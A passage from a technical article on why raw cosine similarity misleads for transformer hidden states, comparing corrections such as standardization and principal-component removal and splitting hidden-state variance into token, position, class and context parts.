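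The $r^2$ columns show the more serious problem. In layer 11 of BERT, removing one of the 768 coordinates left an $r^2$ of 0.046, so the full cosine almost entirely measures that coordinate. A large constant would instead have raised all cosines together and left their order nearly intact. In GPT-2's last layer, the same weakness appears only after three deletions. At the embedding layer, $r^2$ was 0.999 in GPT-2, BERT and XLNet, so the problem develops after that layer.

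### What the rogue dimensions respond to

In all four models, the coordinates with the highest variance took unusual values at full stops, at the first position, or both. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2, two tokens at the first position had an average cosine above 0.99, while two tokens elsewhere averaged 0.623. In RoBERTa, the average for tokens elsewhere was 0.564. Dropping the first position therefore removes some of the distortion but leaves a baseline cosine of about 0.6.

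A coordinate's dominance of the cosine would be justified if that coordinate also affected the model's predictions more than the others did. Timkey and van Schijndel tested this by setting one coordinate at a time to zero in each of the last four layers and measuring how much the predicted probabilities changed. They used the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, averaged over 10,000 predictions. In the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, zeroing the coordinates that dominate the cosine barely changed the predictions. In BERT, the coordinates' contributions to the cosine matched their effects on the predictions more closely.

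Rogue dimensions can still affect the model's predictions. Zeroing one often changed the predictions more than zeroing an ordinary coordinate did, though by far less than its share of the cosine would suggest. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (Parupudi, 2026) also cites a 2021 study by Kovaleva and colleagues in which removing outlier dimensions harmed BERT. Leaving such a coordinate out of a similarity calculation is reasonable, but deleting it from a running model risks harming the model.

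Timkey and van Schijndel then repeated Ethayarajh's measurements with and without the five coordinates that contributed most to the baseline similarity between random tokens at each layer. With all coordinates included, occurrences of the same word in the later layers of GPT-2 and XLNet looked no more alike than random tokens, much as Ethayarajh had reported. Without the five, the baseline never exceeded 0.25 in any layer of any model, and self-similarity stayed well above the baseline in every layer. The baseline was almost certain to fall, because the procedure removes the coordinates that contribute most to it. Nothing in the procedure makes occurrences of the same word stay similar, so their continued similarity is the informative result. It contradicts the conclusion that GPT-2's last layer is almost entirely context-specific. Removing the five coordinates also made intra-sentence similarity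 rise steadily with depth in all four models, including BERT, where Ethayarajh had found a decline.

### Four corrections and where each fails

Timkey and van Schijndel compared four corrections by checking how well the corrected similarities matched human similarity ratings for 4,577 word pairs. They averaged each word's vector over 200 to 500 Wikipedia sentences, which removes most of the effect of context. The test therefore shows whether a correction brings out word meaning, and only indirectly whether it gives a fair measure of stability.

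The simplest correction is to subtract the layer's average hidden state $\mu$ from every vector before taking cosines. In the opening example, this removes the constant 10 and gives cosines of 0.8 and 0. In the version with +10 and −10, the average is already zero, so nothing changes. In experiments, subtracting the mean helped considerably in most models, but not in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where one to three coordinates vary enormously, as in the +10 and −10 version.

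The average has to come from a broad sample of tokens. If a researcher computes it from the occurrences of "bank" alone, the subtraction removes what those occurrences share. For $n$ vectors centred on their own average, the mean dot product over all distinct pairs is negative, so even a very stable token would appear to have no stability.

Standardization adds a second step, dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation $\sigma_i$ over the same sample:

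$$z_i=\frac{h_i-\mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

After standardization, the coordinate that alternated between +10 and −10 alternates between +1 and −1, no larger than any of the other 767. If the remainder is spread evenly over those 767, the average cosine for "bank" returns to about 0.8. In the comparison with human ratings, standardization did best, with consistent gains everywhere except in the early layers of BERT. With standardization, the late layers matched the ratings about as well as the middle layers or better, so the decline in quality earlier studies saw there came mostly from the similarity measure.

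Standardization gives every coordinate the same weight, even those that carry mostly noise. It also treats coordinates one at a time, so it does not correct for a dominant direction that runs across many of them. Suppose each coordinate is the sum of a shared quantity with standard deviation 10 and a part of its own with standard deviation 1. All the $\sigma_i$ are then equal, and dividing by them rescales every vector without changing any angle.

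The sample also needs to exclude the first position of each text. Parupudi cites work that found single coordinates with values in the thousands in large language models. If a coordinate reaches 3,000 at the first position of each 128-token text and varies by about 1 elsewhere, its standard deviation over the whole sample is about 264. Standardization then effectively deletes the ordinary variation in that coordinate.

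Removing principal components deals with directions that run across coordinates. Principal components are the perpendicular directions along which a sample varies most, in order of variance. The procedure subtracts the mean, finds the top $k$ components and removes each vector's projection onto them:

$$X^{(-k)}=\tilde X-\tilde X V_k V_k^{\top}$$

Here the rows of $\tilde X$ are the centred hidden states and the columns of $V_k$ are the top components. Mu and Viswanath introduced this method in 2018 as "all-but-the-top". They suggested removing about one component per hundred coordinates, which gives seven for GPT-2. The method's weakness is that it requires choosing $k$. With seven components removed, similarities in the final layers of RoBERTa and GPT-2 still matched human ratings poorly. Removing only one component worked better in RoBERTa, but no value of $k$ significantly improved the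 match in GPT-2's final layer.

The top components may also contain useful information. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) reviews evidence that syntax can occupy prominent directions and that anisotropy may arise from attention itself. If a leading component separates nouns from verbs, for example, removing it also removes some of the similarity between occurrences of "bank", making the token's representation look less stable than it is.

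Rank correlation (Spearman's $\rho$) needs no sample. It replaces each coordinate's value with its rank within the vector and correlates the ranks. A rogue dimension can only take the highest or lowest rank, however large it is, and in a vector of 768 coordinates the top rank contributes at most 0.004 to the correlation. Ranking improved the match with human ratings in every layer of every model, though often by less than standardization or removing components. Ranking discards the size of the differences, so tiny changes among coordinates near zero can reorder many ranks. It also leaves a raised baseline if many coordinates have moderately different averages, because those coordinates keep similar ranks in every vector. Subtracting the mean first removes this effect.

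### Euclidean distance and the growth of vectors

Replacing the cosine with Euclidean distance exchanges one problem for another. The squared distance splits into a part that depends only on length and a part that depends on the angle:

$$\lVert x-y\rVert^2=(\lVert x\rVert-\lVert y\rVert)^2+2\lVert x\rVert\lVert y\rVert\,(1-\cos(x,y))$$

The constant 10 in the opening example does not affect Euclidean distance, because a coordinate that is the same in every vector cancels in the subtraction. The alternating version is worse than before, because it adds 400 to the squared distance whenever the signs differ, while perpendicular remainders add only 18.

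Real models show this weakness. In layer 9 of GPT-2, Timkey and van Schijndel removed the three coordinates with the highest variance, and the remaining 765 explained 0.2% of the variation in the original distances. In layer 11 of BERT, removing one coordinate left 43%. (Their published Euclidean figures for RoBERTa and XLNet repeat the cosine figures, so they are no guide.)

Vector length causes a separate problem when a researcher compares layers. Two vectors of length 10 with a cosine of 0.8 are 6.3 apart, but at length 100 the same angle puts them 63 apart. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* shows that in Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B, vector lengths and distances between neighbours grow together through the layers, while the average cosine barely changes. A plot of Euclidean distance by layer would suggest that context pushes a token's occurrences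 further apart with each layer, even if the angles between them stayed the same.

*Emergent Causal-Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, within a layer, differences in length between the hidden states of different tokens contribute strongly to Euclidean distance but have little relation to how similar the model's predictions are, and that the angle between the states tracks this similarity better. Scaling every vector to length one removes the effect of length, but the squared Euclidean distance then equals $2-2\cos(x,y)$, so it ranks pairs exactly as the cosine does.

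*Beyond Scalars* (2026) proposes a distance that gives more weight to directions with more influence on the output. The distance between two vectors $x$ and $y$ is $\lVert W_U(x-y)\rVert$, where $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix, which turns the last hidden state into a score for each vocabulary token. This distance suits the last layer best. At a middle layer, later attention and MLPs may use directions that $W_U$ gives little weight, so a small distance does not guarantee a small effect on the output.

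### How large the problem is in current models

Recent models differ so much that a result from one family is a poor guide to another, as with the low baselines of Llama and Mistral and the high one of Pythia. Those figures came from the last tokens of Wikipedia passages, and similarity also varies with the text used. With short sentences from similarity tests, Parupudi found 0.572 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.466 for Mistral-7B, more than twice the earlier figure for Mistral. Part of that gap is probably because many of the sentences end in the same full stop or question mark. Similarity also varies by layer. In the Llama models that Feng and colleagues tested, it jumped at the second layer, fell back, stayed fairly level through the middle and usually rose again near the end.

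The baseline alone doesn't show which correction a model needs. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* reports it alongside the number of principal components needed to explain 98% of the variance. The figures below come from the layer where a measure of sharing between languages is highest.

| Model | Baseline | Components holding 98% of variance |
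|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B | 0.99 | 3,477 |
| XGLM-4.5B | 0.90 | 1,702 |
| BLOOM-7.1B | 0.95 | 2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.99 | 2 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 0.99 | 2 |

OPT and Qwen3 have the same baseline for different reasons. OPT's hidden states share a large offset but vary in thousands of directions, so subtracting the mean may be enough. We can't be sure of this from the number of components needed to explain 98% of the variance, because one component could account for half the variance while the rest is spread over thousands. In Qwen3, nearly all the variation lies in a plane, so cosines would still depend mostly on that plane after subtracting the mean.

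That plane can lack information that the rest of the space contains. In BLOOM-7.1B, Qwen3 and SmolLM3, a probe trained to identify a token's language from the leading components did no better than chance at such layers, while a probe on the remaining directions was right 96% to 99% of the time. Raw cosines could therefore miss a distinction that the hidden states preserve almost perfectly. The plane's lack of language information does not appear to hurt performance, since Qwen3 and SmolLM3 were also the best of the five families at applying skills learned in English to other languages.

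A low baseline doesn't rule out a dominant coordinate either, as the alternating coordinate showed. Parupudi proposes a more direct check, measuring the share of total variance in the highest-variance coordinate. This share was 41% in GPT-2, 15% in Qwen2.5-7B, 6% in a small Pythia and 3% in Mistral-7B. Even 3% is about 130 times an equal share among Mistral's 4,096 coordinates. These figures come from sentence vectors, but they are a reason for caution about the raw homonym similarities Scott and colleagues reported for a larger Qwen2.5.

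In extreme cases, rounding error can overwhelm the signal. *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (2026) compares how twelve models arrange emotions, using the cosines between their hidden states. The arrangement in the base Gemma-3 1B model correlated at only 0.17 to 0.25 with those in the other eleven, including 0.19 with its own instruction-tuned version. The paper attributes this to a baseline similarity so high that rounding and tokenizer noise dominate the remaining differences. This is plausible because bfloat16 can only represent multiples of 4 near 1,000, so the rounding error in one huge coordinate can exceed the value of an ordinary one. Repeating the comparison in 32-bit arithmetic on standardized vectors would test this explanation.

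### What the 2026 comparisons of metrics found

Parupudi tested 19 similarity measures on 19 encoders, models that turn a sentence into one vector, and scored each measure by its rank correlation with human labels on seven datasets. In ten encoders, no coordinate held more than 1% of the variance, and the best alternative to cosine raised the score by only 0.001. In the other nine, which included GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, comparing vectors by rank correlation raised the score by 0.053 over cosine, and comparing them by summed absolute differences raised it by 0.028. Euclidean distance scored slightly worse than cosine. The gain over cosine tended to be larger in encoders whose top coordinate held more of the variance, with a rank correlation of 0.86 between the two.

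The baseline was a weaker predictor because a shared offset raises every cosine without scrambling their order. For example, Multilingual-E5-large has a baseline of 0.707, higher than Qwen2.5-7B's, but its top coordinate holds only 0.2% of the variance, and cosine works well on it.

Correcting the vectors helped more than changing the similarity measure. When Parupudi removed the top ten principal components from the nine affected encoders, cosine's average score rose from 0.324 to 0.417, and the alternative measures' advantage over cosine shrank by 87%. Removing ten random directions shrank it by only 10%, so the improvement did not come simply from having fewer dimensions. Removing the top components lowered cosine's score by 0.014 on the ten unaffected encoders, where those components carried useful information, so doing it by default can hurt models that don't need it.

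*Meaning Contracts* (Godoy Ortiz, 2026) found a similar threshold in four newer models: Gemma 4 E4B, Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen 2.5 3B and Pythia 2.8B. The test used 1,200 sentences in five languages, written to express 40 concepts such as "hot" in ten subject areas. If cosine similarity reflects meaning, sentences about the same concept should be closest, then those from the same subject area, then the rest. With uncorrected vectors, this order held at only two layers, both in Gemma. It still failed after removing one, two or three components, and first appeared in all four models after removing four.

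The correction also improved matching across languages. Godoy Ortiz used cosine to find a sentence's counterpart in another language among 40 candidates, using vectors from halfway through each network. Removing the top components raised the success rate from 23% to 61% in Llama and from 35% to 73% in Qwen, but only from 22% to 33% in Gemma. The uncorrected vectors had grouped sentences mainly by language, whereas the leading components in the Qwen3 result held no information about language. The samples may explain this difference, since one study averaged the tokens of each sentence and the other used separate tokens, and principal components depend on the sample as well as the model. A value of $k$ from either study may therefore be wrong for occurrences of a single word.

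A stronger correction can reverse the result. Mahalanobis distance divides each principal direction by its standard deviation, so all the directions it keeps count equally. By this measure, exact translations were still the closest pairs, but freely worded sentences about the same concept became the most distant, even more than sentences about unrelated subjects. Differences in wording lie along directions of low variance, and the division magnifies them. Neither result is an error, since each measure depends on an assumption about which differences matter. According to *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (2026), cosine assumes that only direction matters, Euclidean distance assumes that length matters and all axes count equally, and Mahalanobis distance assumes that the directions have a particular pattern of correlation.

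Nearest neighbours partly avoid the problem if the question is only whether occurrences of "bank" lie nearer to each other than to other tokens. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* includes a measure based on the languages of each token's five nearest neighbours. Subtracting the mean changed this measure by an average of only 0.003 across 21 models. However, neighbours found by cosine still depend on coordinates with high variance, so using neighbours replaces only the first correction.

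### A checklist for measuring similarity

1. Exclude the first position and any other attention sinks before computing an average, standard deviation or principal component.
2. At each layer, report the baseline, the share of variance in the largest coordinate and the share in the largest principal component. Treat raw cosines with suspicion if one coordinate holds more than about 1% of the variance.
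3. Delete the one, three and five coordinates that contribute most to the cosine, recompute it for the same pairs and report $r^2$.
4. Estimate $\mu$ and $\sigma$ separately for each layer, from a broad sample of tokens in texts that resemble the test texts. Never estimate them from the occurrences of the word under study.
5. Use standardized vectors for the main result, and compute both self-similarity and the baseline from them.
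6. Repeat the analysis with rank correlation and with several values of $k$. If the shape of the curve across layers depends on the correction, report that instead of choosing one curve.
7. Plot vector length separately, and don't use Euclidean distance to compare layers unless the vectors have the same typical length.

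## Splitting the variation between token and context

Self-similarity and the random-pair baseline are both average cosines, and each is hard to interpret without the other. A single number can replace them, the fraction of the variation among hidden states that comes from differences between tokens rather than between occurrences of the same token. Analysis of variance gives this fraction by splitting the total variation in a set of measurements into parts due to known factors and a remainder. It can also include other factors, such as position or part of speech.

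### The token share of variance

Take $N$ occurrences at one layer, $n_t$ of which belong to token $t$. Write $\mu$ for the average of all the hidden states and $\mu_t$ for the average of those belonging to $t$. The total sum of squares then splits exactly into two parts:

$$\sum_i \lVert h_i-\mu\rVert^2=\sum_t n_t\lVert \mu_t-\mu\rVert^2+\sum_t\sum_{i\in t}\lVert h_i-\mu_t\rVert^2$$

The first term on the right is the between-token part and the second is the within-token part. The token share of variance is the between-token part divided by the total.

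Suppose two occurrences of "bank" have hidden states $(3,1)$ and $(3,-1)$, and two of "river" have $(-3,1)$ and $(-3,-1)$. Each hidden state is at a squared distance of 10 from the overall average, $(0,0)$, but only 1 from its own token's average. Guessing the token's average instead of the overall average therefore reduces the mean squared error from 10 to 1, so the token share is $1 - 1/10 = 0.9$.

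*Norm of Mean Contextualized Embeddings Determines their Variance* (Yamagiwa and Shimodaira, 2024) applies this split to language models. It starts from the standard identity that, for any group of vectors, the average squared length $Q$ equals the squared length of the average vector, $M$, plus the variance around that average, $V$. In the sixth layer of BERT, for example, "once" has $Q=494.1$, with $M=239.9$ and $V=254.2$. The word "winked" has almost the same $Q$, 485.6, but $M$ is 404.5 and $V$ is only 81.1. The average vector therefore accounts for 49% of the average squared length for "once" and 83% for "winked".

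### How the share follows from the cosines

If every hidden state is first scaled to length one, $Q$ is 1 for any group, so $V=1-M$. As the earlier derivation of the baseline showed, $M$ is then the average cosine within the group. (This counts each vector's pairing with itself, which hardly matters in a large group.) For the occurrences of token $t$, $M$ is therefore the token's self-similarity $S_t$, and for the whole collection it is the baseline $B$. With $S$ as the average of $S_t$ weighted by token frequency:

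- the total variance is $1-B$
- the within-token variance is $1-S$
- the between-token variance is the difference, $S-B$

$$\text{token share}=\frac{S-B}{1-B}$$

This rescaling turned 0.066 into 0.80 in the earlier example with a constant coordinate of 10, where $S$ was 0.983 and $B$ was 0.917 (assuming that other tokens behave like "bank"). Plain subtraction gave 0.066 because $S-B$ is the between-token variance as a fraction of the total squared length. The constant coordinate accounts for 0.917 of the squared length. Only the remaining 0.083 varies, and 0.066 of that 0.083 comes from differences between tokens.

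Weighting by frequency gives a different result from averaging self-similarity equally over words, because a common word such as "the" can count as much as thousands of rare words together. The baseline $B$ has to include random pairs that happen to share a token. In a sample of ten equally common tokens, these make up a tenth of all pairs, and leaving them out makes $B$ too low.

Small samples inflate the share if a researcher computes it directly from the sums of squares. An average over a few occurrences still contains some of their particular contexts, which then count as a difference between tokens. With $T$ tokens and $N$ occurrences, assigning the token labels at random gives an expected share of $(T-1)/(N-1)$. For 100 tokens with five occurrences each, that is 20%, even though the labels mean nothing. Dividing the within-token sum by $N-T$ and the total by $N-1$ before comparing them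 removes this bias:

$$1-\frac{\text{within}/(N-T)}{\text{total}/(N-1)}$$

This exactly equals the cosine formula if the vectors have unit length, each token has the same number of occurrences, and $S$ and $B$ are averages over pairs of distinct occurrences.

### When one coordinate still distorts the share

In the earlier example, where the large coordinate alternated between +10 and −10 regardless of the token, the token share is only 0.066. This is correct as a share of the total variance, since that coordinate contributes 100 of the 109 units of squared length. But the token still accounts for 80% of the variance in the other coordinates, which this single figure doesn't show.

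A dominant coordinate can also raise the token share. Suppose 5% of tokens are full stops, and one coordinate is 100 for full stops and 0 for all other tokens. That coordinate has a variance of $0.05\times0.95\times100^2=475$, all of it between tokens. If the other coordinates have a total variance of 9 and a token share of 0.2, the overall share is $(475+1.8)/484=0.985$, nearly all of which comes from the difference between full stops and other tokens.

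Standardization deals with both cases by giving every coordinate a variance of 1, so the overall share becomes the plain average of the shares in the separate coordinates. If the rest of the variation is spread evenly over the other 767 coordinates, the share is 0.799 in the alternating example and 0.201 in the full-stop example. Standardized vectors no longer have length one, so the cosine formula doesn't apply and the researcher has to use the sums of squares.

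### How the share changes with depth

Yamagiwa and Shimodaira ran 739,106 sentences from BookCorpus, a collection of novels, through two sizes each of BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2. This gave about 12 million hidden states for some 24,000 tokens. In all six models, the token share of the variation fell with depth as the within-token share rose. This agrees with the decline in self-similarity that Ethayarajh found with a much smaller sample of 1,000 word representations.

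The direction of the trend is better established than its size. Yamagiwa and Shimodaira used hidden states at their original lengths, without standardization, so a coordinate whose variance grows with depth could produce part of the rise. In BERT, they also counted the separate word "ing" and the word ending "ing" as one token, although the two have different embeddings. The sentences average about 16 tokens, so roughly one hidden state in 16 comes from a first position unless the analysis excludes those positions. GPT-2's hidden states at the first position are unlike all others, so if they were included, any word that occurs both there and elsewhere would have a large within-token variance. The BERT and RoBERTa results are more reliable in one respect, because those models normalize the vectors at the end of each layer, which keeps their lengths similar.

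*Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* (2026) also splits the variance of hidden states by token, but it groups positions by the next token rather than the input token. In "the bank of the river", the hidden state at "bank" belongs to the group for "of". The paper covers late-layer hidden states in 14 models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5 families, using tokens that occur at least 50 times in Wikipedia text. Variance within the groups is 79% to 91% of the total in every model except GPT-2 XL, where it is 69%. The identity of the next token therefore explains 9% to 21% of the variance in most of these models. These figures don't measure how much the input token explains.

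### Maximum explainable variance

Ethayarajh's 2019 paper also contains a variance measure, with a result that seems to leave almost no room for a stable token representation. He arranged the $n$ hidden states of one word as the rows of a matrix, computed its singular values $\sigma_1\ge\sigma_2\ge\dots$, and defined the maximum explainable variance as

$$\mathrm{MEV}=\frac{\sigma_1^2}{\sum_i\sigma_i^2}$$

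This is the fraction of the vectors' total squared length that lies along the single best direction. Ethayarajh interpreted it as an upper bound on how well one fixed vector per word could replace the word's hidden states. To correct for anisotropy, he subtracted the same quantity for randomly chosen words. The average result was below 5% in every layer of ELMo, BERT and GPT-2, so he concluded that a fixed vector would be a poor substitute even in the best case. He adds in a Stanford AI Lab blog post that the figure should be 100% if context had no effect.

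These values are hard to reconcile with the definition. The best direction must do at least as well as the direction of the word's average vector $\mu_w$. Projecting $n$ unit vectors onto that direction gives a sum of squares of at least $n\lVert\mu_w\rVert^2$, and their total squared length is $n$. Therefore

$$\mathrm{MEV}\ \ge\ \lVert\mu_w\rVert^2=\frac{1+(n-1)S}{n}$$

where $S$ is the word's self-similarity. With 100 occurrences and a self-similarity of 0.5, MEV has to be at least 0.505. Identical vectors give 1, as the blog article says they should.

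For vectors of unequal length, the same argument gives $\mathrm{MEV}\ge M/Q$. Yamagiwa and Shimodaira's figures for BERT therefore imply an MEV of at least 0.49 for "once" and at least 0.83 for "winked". But Ethayarajh reports an average MEV below 0.05 in all layers of ELMo and BERT, even before subtracting the baseline. Ethayarajh used a version of BERT that distinguishes capitals, while Yamagiwa and Shimodaira used one that does not, but this is unlikely to explain a gap of at least tenfold.

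The reported values therefore suggest that the calculation subtracted each word's average vector first. The paper's definition does not mention this step, but most software for principal component analysis does it by default. MEV then measures whether a word's occurrences differ from their average along one direction or many. For example, if 100 occurrences have a self-similarity of 0.99 and their differences are spread equally over 99 directions, the centred MEV is 1/99, or about 1%, even though a single fixed vector would account for 99% of the squared length. A low centred MEV therefore doesn't limit how well the average could replace the word's individual vectors. Centring also rules out the blog article's 100% for identical vectors, because they have no variance left and the ratio becomes 0/0.

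Another of Ethayarajh's results complicates this explanation. He used each word's first principal component as a fixed vector for the word and tested these vectors on human similarity judgements. On SimLex-999, a standard test of this kind, the vectors from BERT's first layer scored 0.315, against 0.194 for GloVe and 0.239 for FastText, which both learn fixed word vectors directly. The first component is much more likely to make a good word vector if the data were not centred, because it then points roughly along the word's average. With centring, it would show how the word's uses differ from one another.

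Both results would make sense if the calculation were mixed, finding the direction from uncentred vectors but measuring the variance of the projections around their mean. Projections onto a word's average direction may vary little, which would give a small percentage. This is a guess, but it affects what the 5% shows about word senses. Ethayarajh also took the low figure as evidence that the models do not choose from a small set of sense vectors. If "bank" had two sense vectors of equal length, used equally often, the fully centred MEV would be 1, so a low value would rule this out. In the mixed calculation, the two vectors have the same projection onto their average, so the result would be 0, and a low value would not rule out two sense vectors.

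The token share of variance directly measures how well a fixed vector can replace a word's contextual vectors, which is the question behind MEV. The best fixed vector for a word is the average of its vectors across contexts. For unit vectors, this average accounts for a fraction $S$ of the squared length, while a single vector shared by all words accounts for a fraction $B$. The token share, $(S-B)/(1-B)$, is the fraction of the remaining error removed by giving each word its own vector.

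### Position as a second factor

The within-token part contains everything that differs between two occurrences of "bank", including their positions. Song and Zhong (2024), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, separated position from the rest by taking averages. For position $t$ in text $c$ they write

$$h_{c,t}=\mu+\mathrm{pos}_t+\mathrm{ctx}_c+\mathrm{resid}_{c,t}$$

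Here $\mathrm{pos}_t$ is the average at position $t$ over all texts, minus $\mu$, and $\mathrm{ctx}_c$ is the average over all positions in text $c$, minus $\mu$. The decomposition has no term for the token, so most of the difference between "bank" and "river" at the same position in the same text ends up in the residual.

Position was a large component in older models and a small one in Llama 2. Averaged over layers, its size relative to the centred hidden states was 0.76 to 0.84 in GPT-2, about 0.77 in BERT, 0.30 in BLOOM and 0.07 to 0.21 in Llama 2, depending on the text. These ratios compare the strongest single direction among the position averages with the strongest single direction among all the centred vectors, so 0.84 doesn't mean that position explains 84% of the variance. The GPT-2 ratios suggest that a study of that model should subtract the average at each position before attributing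 within-token variation to the surrounding words. The position and text components were nearly at right angles in GPT-2, with an average cosine of about 0.05, so removing one should leave the other mostly intact.

A model can develop a position component even if its design doesn't include one. Dong, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Context Window of Large Language Models via Decomposed Positional Vectors*, used the same averaging method to study versions of the 1.1-billion-parameter TinyLlama, some of which they had retrained without position encoding. After the first layer, only about the first four positions had distinctive averages, but by the seventh layer the averages differed across all positions. Starting every text at the same point and comparing occurrences of a token at similar positions is therefore still useful in newer models.

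### Word, word class and their interaction

Some of the variation within a word is systematic. "Walk" can be a noun or a verb, and the two uses may differ in the same way as the noun and verb uses of every other word, or in a way peculiar to "walk". Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Was Right*, separated these possibilities. They averaged the hidden states of each word $i$ in each class $c$ and split the averages into four terms:

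$$M[i,c]=\mu+\alpha(i)+\beta(c)+\gamma(i,c)$$

The item effect $\alpha$ is what "walk" has in common across its noun and verb uses, and the class effect $\beta$ is what verbs have in common across words. The interaction $\gamma$ is whatever remains. If changing from noun to verb shifts "walk" and "run" by the same vector, there is no interaction. Otherwise, the average shift is part of the class effect, and each word's deviation from that average is part of the interaction.

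The interaction is easy to overestimate. In this study a typical word occurred about 18 times in each class, and 56% to 72% of the variance came from the particular context. If context supplies 70%, the chance errors in averages over 18 occurrences add about 2 percentage points to the apparent interaction, as much as some of the real interactions in the data. Houghton and colleagues removed this noise by splitting the occurrences into two halves, estimating every term in each half, and measuring its size by a dot product between the halves:

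$$\mathbb{E}\big[\hat\gamma_1\cdot\hat\gamma_2\big]=\lVert\gamma\rVert^2$$

The errors in the two halves are independent, so they cancel on average. In simulated data with a known interaction of 0.10, the method recovered 0.100 even when the variance across contexts was fifty times the variance between words and classes.

They applied the method to three Pythia models and three OPT models trained on BabyLM, a small collection of the kind of text children encounter. From 41,095 annotated English sentences, they took 78 word forms that occur as both noun and verb, and 49 nouns that occur as both subject and object, with at least ten occurrences in each class. They first divided each coordinate by its standard deviation, which changed the size of the interaction in the noun–verb comparison by at most 0.004.

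At the embedding layer, the interaction made up between 0.1% and 0.9% of the word-by-class structure, which is the sum of the three effects with context averaged out. It should be near zero there because the embeddings don't yet include any context. It may not be exactly zero, because the study counted "Walk" and "walk" as the same item and Pythia has different embeddings for them. At the deepest layer, the interaction's share had risen to between 4.6% and 24.5%. The class effect also grew with depth.

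| Effect at the deepest layer | Noun or verb | Subject or object |
|---|---|---|
| Item | 66–85% | 83–90% |
| Class | 5–10% | 4–8% |
| Interaction | 10–25% | 5–9% |

Most of a word's average hidden state is therefore the same in both classes. But in the noun–verb comparison, the part of the difference specific to each word was larger than the part shared by all nouns or all verbs. A direction computed as "average verb minus average noun" would therefore miss more than half of the systematic difference between the two uses of a typical word.

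Context accounts for most of the variance in individual hidden states. The next table shows each effect's share of the total variance for the 78 noun–verb words at the deepest layer, and the last column shows the remainder.

| Model | Word | Class | Interaction | Particular context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BabyLM 125M | 36.3% | 3.1% | 4.2% | 56.4% |
| BabyLM 350M | 31.2% | 2.5% | 4.7% | 61.6% |
| BabyLM 1.3B | 25.8% | 1.5% | 3.2% | 69.5% |
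| Pythia 160M | 22.4% | 2.5% | 7.5% | 67.6% |
| Pythia 410M | 20.3% | 3.0% | 7.6% | 69.1% |
| Pythia 1.4B | 18.8% | 2.4% | 6.8% | 72.0% |

The word column approximates the token's share of the variance, and it falls as the models get larger in both families. The subject–object comparison showed the same pattern, with word shares from 24.9% to 38.4%. These figures come from small sets of fairly similar content words. Ordinary text also contains commas, articles and names, which probably differ from one another more than "walk" differs from "run", so its token share could well be higher.

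Most of the interaction seems to depend on how the models combine the context with the particular word. Some of it could simply reflect the preceding text, since "the" often comes before a noun and "to" before a verb. To test this, Houghton and colleagues trained a linear map, using only words outside the study, to predict a word's hidden state from that of the preceding token. Its predictions accounted for 8% to 21% of the interaction at the deepest layer. In the BabyLM models, they accounted for as much as 44% a quarter of the way through the network, and the figure then fell. Replacing the linear map with a small neural network changed these results by at most 3 percentage points.

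They also checked whether the interaction contains information about the class. For each word separately, they removed the direction shared by all words and trained a probe on what was left to tell the two classes apart. In the largest model of each family, the probe was right 90% and 94% of the time for noun versus verb, and 80% and 84% for subject versus object, where chance is 50%.

Such interactions can arise even when the language has no irregularities. Houghton and colleagues trained small networks on artificial languages in which the effects of word and class added up. Networks with a ReLU, a standard non-linear step, still showed a statistically detectable interaction in 45% of runs, against about 5% expected by chance. The interaction was tiny, with a median of 0.6% in the widest networks, so this effect alone would not explain the 10% to 25% in the language models. Linear networks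 cannot produce an interaction from additive inputs.

### When the token and the task explain almost everything

In an artificial setting, researchers can know everything that matters about the context. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (Yan, Yang and Zhong, 2026) trained six-layer models on sequences built from six possible tokens. In one experiment, each sequence came from one of three biased dice. In another, it came from one of three Markov chains, which are tables giving the probability of each next token given the current one. The task is the hidden choice of die or chain, which the model had to infer from the sequence.

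At the end of a long sequence, the task and the current token together explained between 93% and 99.6% of the variance in hidden states, depending on the layer and the experiment. Yan and colleagues then split the explained part into a task effect, a token effect and an interaction. The results for the Markov chains were:

| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unexplained share of all variance | 3.7% | 7.1% | 2.9% | 1.2% | 0.7% | 0.5% |
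| Interaction as a share of the explained part | <0.1% | 0.4% | 1.9% | 12.5% | 42.0% | 51.2% |

In the early layers, a hidden state is very nearly the sum of a task vector and a token vector. By the last layer, half of the explained variance comes from the interaction between task and token, meaning it is specific to particular combinations of the two. The correct prediction depends on both, because the task determines which table of next-token probabilities applies and the current token determines the row. With dice, the next token doesn't depend on the current one, and the interaction never exceeded 1.3%. A growing interaction in late layers can therefore reflect the prediction the model has to make.

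The unexplained share depends heavily on how the researcher describes the context. Yan and colleagues also trained a model on strings of balanced brackets scattered among random tokens, where the correct next bracket can depend on one much earlier. When they described the context by the number of brackets still open, a natural summary of the string so far, 58% to 84% of the variance was unexplained, compared with about 3% when they used the full sequence of brackets. The 56% to 72% that Houghton and colleagues assign to the particular context may likewise contain much structure that word and class do not describe.

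## Testing whether the token can still be read off its hidden state

Even when the token explains little of the variance, its identity can be easy to recover. Suppose each hidden state is the sum of a token part of length 1 and a context part of length 3 at right angles to it, and the context parts of different occurrences are unrelated. Two occurrences of "bank" then have a cosine of

$$\frac{1^2+0}{1^2+3^2}=0.10$$

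and the token share of variance is at most 10%. But if the context parts are at right angles to the token parts of all words, a linear probe can ignore them. It takes the dot product of the hidden state with each token's part, which is 1 for "bank" and less for any other token, so it identifies "bank" every time. Conversely, if a layer gave every token the same hidden state, self-similarity would be 1 but no probe could identify anything.

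### Probes, nearest neighbours and their controls

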